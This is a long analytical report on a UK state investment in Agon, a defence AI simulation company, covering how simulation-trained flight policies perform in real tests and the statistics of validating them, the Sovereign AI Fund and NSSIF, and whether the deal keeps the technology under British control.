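In December 2022, four organisations flew AI programs on the X-62A, a modified F-16, over several days. A safety pilot was on board, and the opponents and weapons were still simulated. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". DARPA had planned to fly small drones first but skipped that stage, which it said saved a year or more.

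The X-62A first flew against a crewed F-16 in September 2023. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The X-62A had no sensors that could follow an opponent in every direction, so the F-16 transmitted its position and movements by data link, according to The War Zone's *Next Big Challenge For AI Dogfighting Is Keeping Track Of Enemies*. The data contained some noise, but a real enemy would not send any. Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the test pilot school, said that even with this help the team saw many differences from the simulation. He would not say which aircraft won.

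The Washington Times reported that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Some of the changes may not have corrected simulation errors, but the number suggests that much work remained after the programs could fly well in simulation. The flights showed that an AI trained in simulation could control a real fighter in a close-range fight, but not that it could find an uncooperative enemy or win.

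### A racing drone that beat human champions

The Swift racing drone provides better evidence, because its developers published the results of every race. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, trained Swift's control policy in simulation and raced the drone against three human champions. The real track had seven gates and a 75-metre lap, and the drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion. Swift used only its onboard sensors and computer.

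Swift won 15 of the 25 races, including most of its races against each champion, and recorded the fastest race time by half a second. If the races were independent, a 95% confidence interval for its win rate runs from about 41% to 77%. Swift clearly raced at champion level, but 25 races are too few to prove that it was better than the champions.

Kaufmann and colleagues needed real flight data as well as simulation. They write that a policy trained purely in simulation performs poorly on real hardware unless developers correct for the differences between the two. They flew the drone around the actual race track and recorded its sensor readings while external cameras measured its true position. From these recordings they built statistical models of how the drone's position estimates and movements differed from the simulation. They then added these models to the simulator and trained the policy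 further.

A defence company can do the same for the flight behaviour of its own drone, but it usually can't record data at the place where the drone will fight or against the enemy's current equipment. Swift's perception system could fail if the track looked different from how it had during training, for example because the lighting had changed. Swift also had no information about its opponent's position, and four of its ten losses came from collisions with the other drone.

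Later projects have relaxed some of these limits. *MonoRace* (2026) describes an event in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 where autonomous drones and human pilots both raced. The autonomous drones were again not supposed to rely on external tracking systems. *SkyDreamer* (2025) reports a policy that turns simplified camera images directly into motor commands. After learning in simulation, it flew a real drone through manoeuvres such as an inverted loop, even though the images were poor. Racing still has fixed gates and known rules, and no competitor tries to blind the drone's camera.

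### Fighter aircraft in 2025 and 2026

The closest European precedent for Agon's plans is Centaur, Helsing's air combat AI. Helsing (2025) said that Centaur learned through self-play and could gain decades of simulated combat experience in 24 hours. On 28 May and 3 June 2025, Centaur controlled a Gripen E, a Swedish Saab fighter, over the Baltic Sea. In practice combat beyond visual range, where aircraft detect and attack each other from a distance, it signalled when the pilot should fire. A safety pilot could take back control at any time.

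Centaur used the Gripen's own sensors, which addressed a major limitation of the X-62A tests. Breaking Defense reported that in the third of three flights, the sensors tracked a real Gripen D as the opponent. Sensing in these long-range tests was in one way easier than in a dogfight, because aircraft at long range cross each other's field of view more slowly.

Helsing claimed that Centaur already had "human-level capabilities" for controlling aircraft in complex missions. Helsing's announcement didn't include the number of engagements, the win rate or a comparison with the simulated results, and it didn't mention jamming or decoys. Three flights can show that the software works on the aircraft, but they are far too few to measure how reliable it is.

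Four further results or tests followed in 2026:

- In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was controlling an F-16 from the ordinary fleet, fitted with a kit that connects the AI to its flight controls and sensors. A pilot stayed in the cockpit and could switch the AI off. Valpiani, by then a DARPA programme manager, said that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI.
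- In September, Helsing reported that Centaur had repeatedly beaten human pilots in simulated air combat for its planned uncrewed jet, the CA-1 Europa. n-tv's *Helsings Drohnenjet düpiert in Simulation menschliche Piloten* (2026) put the jet's first real test flight in 2027. Helsing therefore could not yet have checked the simulated aircraft against flight data from the real one.
- On 3 November, Saab announced its own family of AI agents for future fighters, according to Kolibowski (2026), in *Saab unveils AI agents for future fighters, tested aboard Gripen E*. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* describes them as trained in simulation.
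- One of Saab's agents had already flown a Gripen E autonomously in scenarios beyond visual range, as Singsit (2026), in *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials*, reported.

Moving a policy from a simulator to a real fighter is therefore no longer exceptional, and at least two European companies have done it. There is less public evidence about reliability, and none of these announcements included a failure rate.

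### What 10,000 clean runs prove

Suppose an interceptor completes n simulated runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 10,000 runs without a failure, the bound is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. A tester could reasonably say that the interceptor fails in at most about 1 in 3,300 cases like those in the simulator.

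The bound doesn't cover other cases. Suppose that 1% of real missions involve conditions missing from the simulator, such as a new type of jamming, and that the interceptor fails in half of them. Even if the simulator is perfect for the other 99%, the real failure rate could be:

0.99 × 0.03% + 0.01 × 50% ≈ 0.53%

This is about 1 failure in 190 missions, almost eighteen times the bound. More simulated runs would barely help, because nearly all the failures come from the missing conditions. A million clean runs would lower the bound to 0.0003%, but the real rate could still be 0.50%. The 1% and the 50% are only examples, and testers can't measure either number inside the simulator.

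Ordinary live testing could easily miss the problem too. With a failure rate of 0.53%, there is a 59% chance that 100 live flights would all succeed, and testers would need about 565 flights for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. But if they suspected the new type of jamming and flew only in those conditions, five flights would give a 97% chance. A few live tests aimed at the simulator's likely weaknesses can therefore be more likely to reveal a failure than hundreds of routine ones.

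The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. If a company tests 100 scenarios and repeats each one 100 times with trivial changes, it has 10,000 runs but may have only 100 independent results, which would raise the bound from 0.03% to about 3%. The formula further assumes that the developers leave the policy unchanged. If they correct each failure and repeat the same test until the system passes, the final clean result is little evidence of how it will perform in new scenarios.

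### Combining simulated and live tests

Self-driving car developers have the same statistical problem. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving to show that a car's fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers. Changes to the software can require new evidence. Developers therefore replace simulated parts with real ones in stages:

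- In software-in-the-loop testing, the actual control software runs in a simulated world.
- In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the vehicle's real computer or other equipment receives simulated inputs. This can reveal delays that don't occur on a laboratory computer.
- In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real vehicle moves while some of its surroundings are virtual. The X-62A's flights against simulated opponents followed this principle.
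- In a full live trial, the vehicle, its surroundings and the opponent are all real, though the weapons may not be.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* describes a similar sequence for American air combat AI: first a digital test environment, then the X-62A to explore new behaviour, and finally flights of uncrewed aircraft for validation.

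Results from real-world tests should also be used to correct the simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend testing a policy in the real environment, adjusting the simulator to match what happened, and training again. To find the source of a difference between simulated and real behaviour, *Physical AI* recommends sending identical commands to the simulated and the real machine and comparing their responses. If both are commanded to turn and only the real one overshoots, the error is in the simulated physics or motors, not in the policy.

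A few live tests can disprove a simulator's predictions, even though they can't establish a very low failure rate. Suppose the simulator predicts that an interceptor will succeed 95% of the time, but the interceptor succeeds in only 14 of 20 live flights. If the prediction were right, a result this bad would happen about once in 3,000 sets of 20 flights. Testers should write down the prediction before the flights, because developers who already know the result can usually find simulator settings that reproduce it.

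A simulated test can include real parts or real data and still be unconvincing. Lambertenghi and colleagues examined 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving tests, and 94% reported some procedure for measuring the gap or checking a remedy. Only 61 studies, about a quarter, used more than one of the main types of measurement, such as sensor accuracy, vehicle movement and safety outcomes. Realistic camera images, for example, don't show that a car will brake in the same situations on a real road. Driving has had far more public research than simulated combat, so defence buyers should not expect this question to be settled in their field.

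### What a simulator needs before its results count

US Department of Defense Instruction 5000.61 divides the approval of a simulator into verification, validation and accreditation. Verification checks that the software correctly implements its designers' description. Validation checks how accurately the simulator represents the real world for its intended use. Accreditation is an official decision that the simulator is acceptable for a specific purpose.

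Approval of a simulator for one purpose doesn't extend to others. A simulator might be accurate enough to compare two search patterns for a drone but not to estimate how often the drone would mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy. For the second, evaluators would need evidence of how accurately the simulator reproduces camera images, types of aircraft and weather, and they would need to know which conditions that evidence doesn't cover.

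Title 10 of the US Code requires major weapons programmes to complete operational testing before full-scale production, and an assessment based only on computer modelling or simulation does not count.

These requirements are hard to meet for Agon's most attractive scenarios. Test ranges can rarely stage a mass drone attack, so there is little live data for validating a simulated one. Evaluators could check parts of the simulation separately, such as the flight of one drone, the radar's response to ten drones and the effect of jamming on one radio, but they would still have to assume that the parts interact correctly when there are 200 drones. Records from Ukraine could help if they are detailed enough. Agon has not announced that any government has accredited its software.

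### Can the company that trains a model also validate it?

In the Cabinet Office announcement, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said Agon would contribute to efforts to make defence AI reliable and trustworthy. But if Agon also trains models, critics can reasonably object that it would be assessing its own models.

The conflict is partly commercial, since Agon would lose sales if its tests showed that its own models were unsafe. But a technical problem would remain even if everyone at Agon were honest. Suppose the Agon Engine understates air resistance in tight turns. A model trained there may learn turns that work only in that simulator, while a rival's model trained elsewhere would not. If a government then compared the two in Agon's arena, Agon's model would win because it had learned the simulator's error.

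It is normal for a company like Agon to test its own products. In-house tests help find faults, and the people who built a simulator often know its weaknesses best. The problem arises when a buyer treats those tests as the final evidence that a system works. Several safeguards could help, but each addresses a different part of the problem.

A separate test set of scenarios that the developers never use for training guards against memorisation, but not against the error in the example above. Each time developers see a score and adjust the model, they also learn something about the test set, which makes it less useful.

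An independent evaluator removes more of the conflict of interest. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, DeMay and colleagues write, the competitors were responsible only for their own programs, while APL supplied the simulator, built the test opponents and evaluated the results. APL also planned to evaluate control programs in the next stage of DARPA's research, but DARPA lists it among the four organisations whose own programs flew on the X-62A. Few organisations have the necessary skills, so the same experts tend to do both jobs.

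Lockheed Martin uses a weaker form of separation in its AI Fight Club. The company built the simulated arena, the organisers choose the scenarios, and government representatives take part in the events. Competitors receive the scoring measures in advance, which makes the contest fair and predictable but also lets teams train for the score. That is acceptable in a competition, but a safety evaluation needs some tests that the developers can't prepare for.

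The Ministry of Defence could write test scenarios from its own intelligence, keep them secret, and run them on a model that Agon can no longer change. It could also run them in a second simulator from another supplier. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite studies in which different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system. If a model did well only in Agon's simulator, evaluators would know to check whether its performance depended on an error in that simulator. Agreement between the two simulators would be weaker evidence, because both could contain the same error.

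This would require money and skilled staff, and the ministry would still need some live trials to check both simulators. The evaluators should also be independent of the two state funds, because the government now has a financial interest in Agon's success. Agon could make their work easier by publishing its simulator's predictions before a set of live test flights and the results afterwards, including the failures.

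## What are the two government funds, and why did they invest together?

The state now owns part of Agon through two funds with different aims. The Sovereign AI Fund helps AI companies grow in Britain, while NSSIF looks for technology that the armed forces and security services may want to use. Both invest through the same state-owned company, British Technology Investments Ltd (BTI), so they are less separate than the announcement of a joint deal suggests.

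### How the Sovereign AI Fund began

The government allocated the fund's money in the 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the science department's share included up to £500 million for a new Sovereign AI Unit. Later that year, the government named venture capitalist James Wise as the unit's chair.

The unit opened on 16 April 2026. In the UK government's launch announcement, *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, ministers compared it to a venture capital fund "with the muscle of the state behind it". They also mentioned £282 million for research and development at AI startups, including the creation of new datasets. The announcement did not make clear whether this money is part of the £500 million. If it is, about £218 million remains for buying shares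 and everything else, which is enough for 21 investments of £10 million.

The fund's first purchase of shares was in Callosum, a London company that writes software to let different types of computer chip work together on AI tasks. Six other startups received time on government supercomputers, and two of them work in fields close to Agon's. Cosine develops AI models and coding agents for defence and other regulated industries. Odyssey, the company behind PROWL, builds world models, and the government listed defence, autonomous systems and simulation among their uses. The fund was therefore supporting defence-related AI from its first day. It may also have helped a future competitor of Agon, since Odyssey's models could one day generate the kind of test environments that Agon plans to sell.

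### What the fund offers besides money

Every company the fund invests in gets visa decisions within one working day and its first ten visas for research staff free. Agon should qualify, and it plans to spend part of its new funding on hiring engineers and researchers.

The fund can also give a startup up to 1 million GPU hours on the AI Research Resource, the government's network of supercomputers. A GPU hour is one hour's use of a GPU, the type of chip on which developers train most large AI models. A million GPU hours is enough to run 1,000 chips for about six weeks. If a commercial supplier charged £2 per GPU hour, they would cost £2 million, which is more than the fund's smallest investments.

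Agon could use such an allocation to run simulations or train its planned foundation models, but it would have to apply for one. Sovereign AI's *Procurement* lists four criteria: relevance to British capability, technical quality and research ambition, a path to growth, and a real need for the computing power. Neither fund appears to have announced an allocation for Agon.

In return for supercomputer time, some startups gave the fund a right of first refusal on future investments. This usually means that a company must offer the holder a deal before accepting the same deal from someone else. If a private investor agreed to buy £5 million of new shares in a startup, for example, the fund could buy them instead at the same price. This gives taxpayers a chance to profit from computing time that the startup received free. It can also discourage private investors, who may spend weeks negotiating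 a deal and then lose it to the state. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Sovereign AI Fund* counts five of these agreements, including one in defence and security. Nobody has said whether the fund has a similar right over Agon's next funding round.

The government can also become a startup's customer. In the UK government's *100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, Sovereign AI offers to be an early buyer of products that have moved beyond basic research. The competition also covers national security, and one part, run with the National Cyber Security Centre, is about the security and resilience of AI agents. Agon has not named a customer, so a government contract could be worth more to it than the fund's investment, because a contract would show that someone wants to use the product rather than only that someone expects the company to become more valuable.

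### Agon compared with Fractile

By the time the fund invested in Agon, it had bought shares in at least six other companies. Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* reports that the first three included Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design medicines, and Ineffable Intelligence, which develops new learning algorithms. The fifth was the chip designer OLIX, according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips*. The fund made at least seven investments in just over seven months, which suggests that it isn't as slow and bureaucratic as some venture capitalists had predicted in Tech.eu's report on the launch, though it doesn't show whether the fund chose well.

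The Sovereign AI Fund invested in Fractile, another chip designer, twelve days before it invested in Agon. According to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026), Fractile raised more than £500 million in a Series C, a later funding round that companies usually use to expand. Investors valued it at over £5 billion. The British Business Bank, a state-owned bank that helps smaller companies find finance, invested alongside the fund.

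If the fund paid £10 million, the top of its usual range, it contributed less than 2% of Fractile's round and owns less than 0.2% of the company. The same amount would have been about 19% of Agon's round and bought up to 2.9% of Agon. A 2.9% stake in Fractile would have cost about £145 million, more than a quarter of the fund's original budget. The fund may have paid more than £10 million for its Fractile stake, because Sovereign AI says that limit applies to early-stage companies. Even so, the state is likely to be a more important shareholder in Agon than in Fractile.

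### The extra money in the 2026 Budget

The government increased the fund's budget in October 2026, but its announcements give different figures for the increase. Four days before the Budget, HM Treasury promised an additional £60 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Koopman (2026) reported the same figure on Budget day in *Budget 2026*, an article for the newspaper City AM. But the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund* (2026), which announced the Agon deal in November, says the Chancellor had announced an additional £140 million at the Budget.

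Both figures could be correct if they describe different things. The Treasury wrote that the £60 million would improve the fund's ability to "invest directly" in British AI companies. The £140 million may include that sum plus £80 million for other support, such as research grants or government contracts. This is a guess, and the Cabinet Office may instead have made a mistake.

The fund's website, which now lists Sovereign AI's size as "£600M+", gives some support to the larger figure. Adding £140 million to the original £500 million gives £640 million, while adding £60 million gives only £560 million. But the website might also count the £100 million competition, which would put the total above £600 million with either Budget figure.

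The safer figure for new money to buy shares is £60 million, because it comes from the Treasury, which controls public spending and stated what the money was for. That would pay for six more investments at £10 million per company, or fourteen if the whole £140 million were available.

The Budget also gave the fund a new focus on physical and industrial AI, which means AI that controls machines or works inside factories, energy systems and transport. Sovereign AI's earlier strategy listed five areas: medical research, efficient computing, AI for science, new types of model, and AI governance and safety. That list did not include robots or autonomous machines, but the website now includes both under physical and industrial AI.

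Agon fits that heading well, because it wants to train models for machines that act in the physical world. The Cabinet Office announced the investment less than four weeks after the Budget. Venture investors usually take weeks or months to examine a company and agree terms, so the fund was probably already considering Agon when the Chancellor announced the new focus. The fund may not have needed the new focus to invest in Agon, since it also invests in testing and assurance, and its website mentions defence as a field where AI systems will have to earn trust.

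### Which department runs the fund

In April the Sovereign AI Fund belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Andy Burnham, the prime minister, abolished DSIT during the summer, so by November the Cabinet Office was announcing the fund's investments. According to the Cabinet Office fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (22 July 2026), AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office. Much of the work on science and new companies went to an enlarged business department, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST).

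The fact sheet mentions neither the Sovereign AI Fund nor BTI. In September, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reported that ministers had admitted parts of the former department had still not been reassigned.

The Cabinet Office most likely runs the fund now. It is responsible for AI strategy, it issued both November announcements, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, spoke for the government in both. DBIST's name also appears on the Fractile announcement, probably because the British Business Bank took part in that deal and the July changes gave DBIST closer links to the bank.

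It is less clear which department now owns BTI. In May, Narayan described BTI as DSIT's company, and the government doesn't appear to have named its new parent department since. This matters because, if Agon failed or a foreign company offered to buy it, Parliament would need to know which department's ministers and officials had to explain the decision about the public's shares.

### NSSIF's money and methods

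NSSIF is the older fund and has closer ties to defence. British Business Bank's *National Security Strategic Investment Fund* calls NSSIF the government's "corporate venturing arm" and describes it as a joint initiative between the government and the bank. In corporate venturing, a large company normally buys small stakes in startups whose products it may want to use. For example, a carmaker might invest in a battery startup partly for profit and partly to learn about the technology before its competitors do. NSSIF does the same for the organisations responsible for national security and defence.

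NSSIF buys shares directly in a company when there is a strong strategic case, as it did with Agon. It also puts money into private venture funds with similar interests, which then choose companies themselves. British Technology Investments (BTI) says it is the company through which NSSIF invests.

NSSIF also pays selected companies to test and adapt their technology with the people who would use it, and it advises government departments on new products. Such a trial could let military users compare the simulator's predictions with live exercises, which would give Agon some of the evidence its software still lacks. Neither Agon nor NSSIF appears to have announced one.

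NSSIF usually invests in seed or Series A rounds, takes a minority stake and lets another investor lead, according to *National Security Strategic Investment Fund*, a written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2026). The Agon deal followed this pattern. Because NSSIF does not lead, it needs fewer staff to negotiate but has less influence over the terms.

Narayan also said that NSSIF's direct equity investments totalled £8.6 million in the financial year 2024–25, which makes a large NSSIF stake in Agon less likely. A £10 million investment in Agon would have exceeded that year's total. If NSSIF had divided the £8.6 million equally among five companies, each would have received about £1.7 million, enough to buy roughly 0.5% of Agon at the November price.

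NSSIF has more money now, so its investments may have grown. It can invest up to £330 million over the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30, according to *National Security Strategic Investment Fund* (Narayan, 2025). This averages £82.5 million a year, almost ten times the 2024–25 figure. The comparison probably overstates the increase, because the £330 million may also pay for stakes in venture funds. NSSIF does not reserve any of the money for defence alone.

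NSSIF made a similar defence investment in Greenjets, a British company that makes propulsion systems and airframes. Greenjets raised $40 million in a Series A led by the venture firm Blossom Capital. The NATO Innovation Fund, which invests in defence and security startups for a group of NATO countries, also took part. As with Agon, NSSIF named the lead investor and the size of the round but not its own contribution.

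Greenjets had shown much more than Agon when NSSIF invested. It was growing to more than 250 staff as it increased production, and the Ministry of Defence had selected it to develop a low-cost drone interceptor, with demonstration trials due later that year. Agon had no finished product, and the ministry had not publicly selected it for any project. Its investors relied much more on the founders' experience and on whatever they saw in private.

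### How the funds differ

The table compares the funds' usual practice, which may differ from the terms of the Agon deal.

| | Sovereign AI Fund | NSSIF |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Build large AI companies that stay in Britain | Give national security and defence bodies access to new technology |
| Budget | Up to £500m at launch, plus £60m or £140m from the 2026 Budget | Up to £330m for 2026–27 to 2029–30 |
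| Stage | From a company's first funding to late rounds such as Fractile's | Usually seed or Series A |
| Technology | AI | AI, quantum technology, space and other emerging fields |
| Help besides money | Supercomputer time, fast visas, datasets, government contracts | Paid trials with users, advice to government buyers |
| Disclosure | Announces companies but not the amount invested in each | Names many of its companies and publishes a yearly total |

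The two funds judge success differently. Wise told Tech.eu that a company must have the potential to be "a huge commercial success". Narayan wrote that NSSIF invests for national security and defence, with wider economic benefits in addition. A company that supplied a small but essential product to the armed forces might suit NSSIF but be too small for the Sovereign AI Fund, while a profitable AI company with no military use would suit only the Sovereign AI Fund.

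It is less obvious how Agon meets NSSIF's dual-use requirement. The British Business Bank describes NSSIF's companies as having technology that could be used in both the private sector and national security, but everything Agon has publicly described is military. Its software might also train civilian robots or test delivery drones, but neither fund has named a civil use for it. NSSIF may interpret the requirement loosely, or Agon may have civil plans that it has not announced. NSSIF's *Our priorities* lists autonomy and "AI security and assurance" among the fund's interests in AI, and Agon clearly fits both.

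### Who approves an investment

Ministers set the Sovereign AI Fund's mission, budget and how much risk it can take, but they do not normally choose companies. According to *Sovereign AI Fund* (Narayan, 2026), an independent investment committee makes the vast majority of individual decisions, using authority delegated by BTI's board. The board may decide exceptional cases itself. A separate strategy board oversees the whole programme.

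"Independent" here seems to mean independent of ministers. In a second answer on the same day, Narayan wrote that the fund's managing partner, a civil servant, chairs the investment committee. The committee can approve investments up to a set limit and reports to BTI's board every month. Narayan did not give the limit, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee or the board approved the Agon investment. Less information is public about how NSSIF approves its deals.

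Suzanne Ashman is Sovereign AI's managing partner. She was previously a general partner at the venture firms LocalGlobe and Latitude, according to the fund. The fund's listed investment team also includes Joséphine Kant and Will Bushby, who spoke for the fund about Agon.

An MP asked in May how the government would handle Ashman's possible conflicts of interest. Narayan replied that Ashman does not take part in decisions that might involve a real or perceived conflict with her personal or financial interests, and that she had agreed the details with DSIT's permanent secretary, the department's most senior official. Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026) repeated this in August. By then the government had announced the end of DSIT, and the declaration did not name a department to enforce the agreement afterwards.

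Wise's position raises a similar question. London Tech Week's *James Wise* describes him as both chair of the Sovereign AI Fund and a partner at Balderton Capital, a venture firm that invests in European technology companies. Unlike in Ashman's case, there appears to be no public statement about how the fund manages this. It may have unpublished rules, because public bodies normally require board members to declare their interests.

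The risk of a conflict of interest is clearest when a company Balderton has invested in asks the fund for money. A less obvious conflict could arise if the fund considered backing a competitor of such a company. The chair might also see confidential plans from startups that Balderton would like to invest in. Wise has said that the fund will introduce the founders it backs to leading investors, who could include Balderton, when they need larger sums.

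Balderton is not among Agon's known shareholders, and there is no evidence that Wise influenced the investment improperly. But at Balderton he works with Quantum Systems, a German drone maker that could become a customer of Agon, or a competitor if Agon begins selling models that control drones. The fund could reduce doubts by publishing whether Wise sees applicants' confidential information, whether he votes on investments, and whether he stepped aside from the decision on Agon.

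### Reasons for a joint investment

The government has explained why it wanted to support Agon but not why it used two funds. The Cabinet Office made almost the same general case for the deal as it did for Fractile, and the two announcements share an identical sentence about sovereign capabilities, overseas technology and jobs. The general case is therefore weak evidence of why the funds chose Agon in particular.

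Bushby was more specific, saying that the UK and Europe need to be able to build defence AI as well as use it. He also praised the founders' experience and the team they had assembled. The announcement described NSSIF's investment as part of the fund's commitment to technology with clear relevance to national security. Either argument could have justified one fund investing alone.

The most plausible explanation is that the funds offer different kinds of help, though neither has confirmed it. Agon needs computing power and AI researchers, which the Sovereign AI Fund can help it get. It also needs military users to try its product and criticise it, and NSSIF has contacts with them. The funds' expertise may also have helped them check the company before investing. AI specialists could judge Agon's plans for foundation models, while NSSIF could ask people in defence whether the simulated battlefield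 would solve a real problem.

Investing together was probably also easy to arrange. Both funds use BTI, and Narayan answered parliamentary questions about both before the reorganisation. The British Business Bank, another public investor, had already taken part in the Sovereign AI Fund's deals with Ineffable Intelligence and Fractile. Wise told Tech.eu in April that the fund and the bank were working "hand in glove".

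A joint investment also lets the state put more money into a company while each fund keeps to its normal limits, but it does not reduce the risk to taxpayers. For example, if the Sovereign AI Fund paid £6 million and NSSIF paid £2 million, the public would lose £8 million if Agon failed, the same as if one fund had paid the whole amount.

The funds may also have wanted to help Agon win customers. A foreign defence ministry might be more willing to meet a young company that has support from two parts of the British government. However, the joint deal may not be two independent endorsements. The funds have different aims and may have carried out separate checks, but they invest through one company and could have relied on the same evidence. An order from the Ministry of Defence would be a stronger endorsement, because military users would be choosing the product for their own work.

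If BTI holds all the shares, Agon's shareholder records may show a single holding for both funds. The public would then be able to see the size of the state's total stake, but not how much each fund contributed.

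## Does the investment keep the technology under British control?

The investment alone does not put Agon's technology under British control. The two funds probably own only a few per cent of the company, and no published term of the deal requires Agon to keep its code or staff in Britain. The government has stronger powers under laws on takeovers and military exports, which would apply to Agon even if the funds had never invested.

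The Cabinet Office presented the deal as a way to strengthen sovereign capabilities and anchor them "on home soil". A sovereign capability is one that a state can use, maintain and change without permission from another state or a foreign company. Hardly any country has such control over every part of a modern weapon, so the practical test of British control is what Britain could still do with Agon's software if a foreign owner, supplier or government stopped cooperating.

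### Five tests of control

| Test | What would give Britain control | What is public about Agon |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | A British veto over a sale | Small state stake, no known veto |
| Staff and code | Engineers in Britain who can rebuild the software | Offices in London and Berlin, no figures for either |
| Use and modification | A licence that lets the armed forces change the software | No announced contract with the Ministry of Defence |
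| Chips and cloud computing | Computers that a foreign supplier can't switch off | No named suppliers |
| Wartime access | A working copy on military computers | No announced arrangement |

Wraight reported that the government requires every startup Sovereign AI supports to have a meaningful UK presence, through its founders, leadership, operating headquarters or a large share of its staff. Any one of these seems to be enough, so Agon could keep its headquarters in London while most of its engineers worked in Berlin. The government has not said what would happen if a company met the condition when it received the money but later moved away.

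Owning shares in a software company gives no right to use its software. The Ministry of Defence would need a licence, and the terms would determine whether it could alter the software itself. If an enemy began jamming a new radio frequency, for example, the ministry might want to add the jamming to the simulator within days. Its own engineers could do this if the licence included the source code and permission to alter it. Otherwise, the ministry would have to wait for Agon to make the change.

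Agon almost certainly depends on foreign chips, because American companies design nearly all advanced AI chips and a Taiwanese company makes most of them. The government's own supercomputers also depend on foreign chips, such as the Nvidia chips in Isambard-AI in Bristol. A ban on new exports would not disable chips already in Britain, but an American cloud company could suspend a customer's account the same day. Agon's software would therefore be safer on the ministry's own machines than on rented ones.

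The deal could still reduce dependence on American simulation software, even if the chips it runs on remain American. A British drone maker that now tests its products in an American company's simulator could use Agon's instead.

In wartime, the ministry would need an installed copy that works without an outside connection, and people who know how to run it. It could also ask Agon to place the source code in escrow, so that an independent company would hold a copy and release it if Agon failed or stopped supporting the product.

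### What a small shareholder can do

Under the Companies Act 2006, shareholders decide most matters put to them by a simple majority. Some decisions, such as changing the articles of association (the company's constitution), need a special resolution, which requires at least 75% of the votes. A shareholder with more than 25% of the votes can therefore block a special resolution alone. If the state held 2.9% of Agon and every shareholder voted, it would need allies with just over 22% more to block one.

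Shareholders with 5% can make the directors call a general meeting. The two funds might reach that level together if both invested near the top of the likely range. They could then propose replacing a director, but they would lose the vote without support from much larger shareholders.

Directors make most of the decisions that affect British control of the technology, normally without a shareholder vote. They can choose an American cloud provider, open a laboratory abroad or sell to a foreign customer. A minority shareholder can go to court if the company treats it unfairly, but the court would consider harm to its interests as a shareholder, which probably wouldn't include damage to national defence.

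A contract can add much stronger rights. The state could ask for a board seat, regular information about customers and security, or a veto over a sale, new foreign shareholders and the transfer of source code abroad.

In many venture deals, investors can use their vetoes only if holders of a majority of their class of shares agree. A £10 million investment would have bought about 19% of the Series A shares, so the other buyers could outvote the fund. A veto that the state could use alone would protect British control much better than a few more shares.

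A golden share is a more formal kind of veto. It is a single share, often worth £1, whose special rights appear in the company's articles. The British government has golden shares in BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce, whose articles limit the votes that a foreign shareholder can hold. The other shareholders can't vote away a properly drafted golden share on their own, because changing its rights requires the government's consent.

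No announcement or report mentions a golden share in Agon. The public could see one in the company's articles, which Companies House publishes, but could not see a veto in a private agreement. A golden share could lower the price of Agon's shares, because buyers would know that the government might refuse the highest bidder. A fund that invests on commercial terms may therefore have a reason to avoid one.

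### The power to screen takeovers

Ministers can block or change a takeover even if the government owns no shares in the company. Under the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, an investor generally gains control of a company when its share of the ownership or votes rises above 25% or 50%, or reaches 75%. It also gains control if its votes let it pass or block any class of resolution. If the company works in one of 17 sensitive areas, the investor must notify the government and wait for approval. The Act generally sets no minimum turnover or deal value, according to the law firm Ashurst, so it can cover a startup without revenue.

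Agon probably falls into at least two of the 17 areas. The government's guidance on notifiable acquisitions, *National Security and Investment Act* (2024), covers AI work whose purpose is identification or tracking, advanced robotics, or cyber security. Its robotics examples include autonomous vehicles and digital twinning (making a virtual copy of a real machine). A separate area covers companies that develop military software on the export control lists.

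Agon is less certain to fall within the defence area, which covers companies that hold classified material and suppliers to the Ministry of Defence, including subcontractors at every level. Agon could be covered without its own contract with the ministry if it supplied a drone maker that had one. A direct contract on the ministry's standard terms would separately require Agon to notify the ministry before a change of control.

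An investor with 25% or less can still have what the Act calls material influence over a company's policy. Shoosmiths' *The National Security and Investment Act 2021*, a law firm's guide, says the rights that can create it include the right to appoint directors, options to buy shares and intellectual property rights. Investors don't have to notify the government of material influence, but ministers can examine it by "calling in" the deal. A foreign company could therefore buy 24% of Agon and appoint a director without needing approval first, though it would risk a later investigation.

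Ministers can also call in the purchase or licensing of an asset, such as source code or an algorithm. This matters because a buyer might want Agon's simulator without the rest of the company. The rules are weaker if a foreign company hires Agon's best engineers but takes no code or other protected information, because engineers can change jobs and use what they know about building a simulator.

For deals completed without notification, ministers normally have five years to act, but only six months once they know about the deal. It is not public whether anyone notified the government of Agon's Series A. The buyers together acquired at most 15.6% of the company, so no new investor could have passed 25%. An earlier investor could have passed it only if it already owned a large stake.

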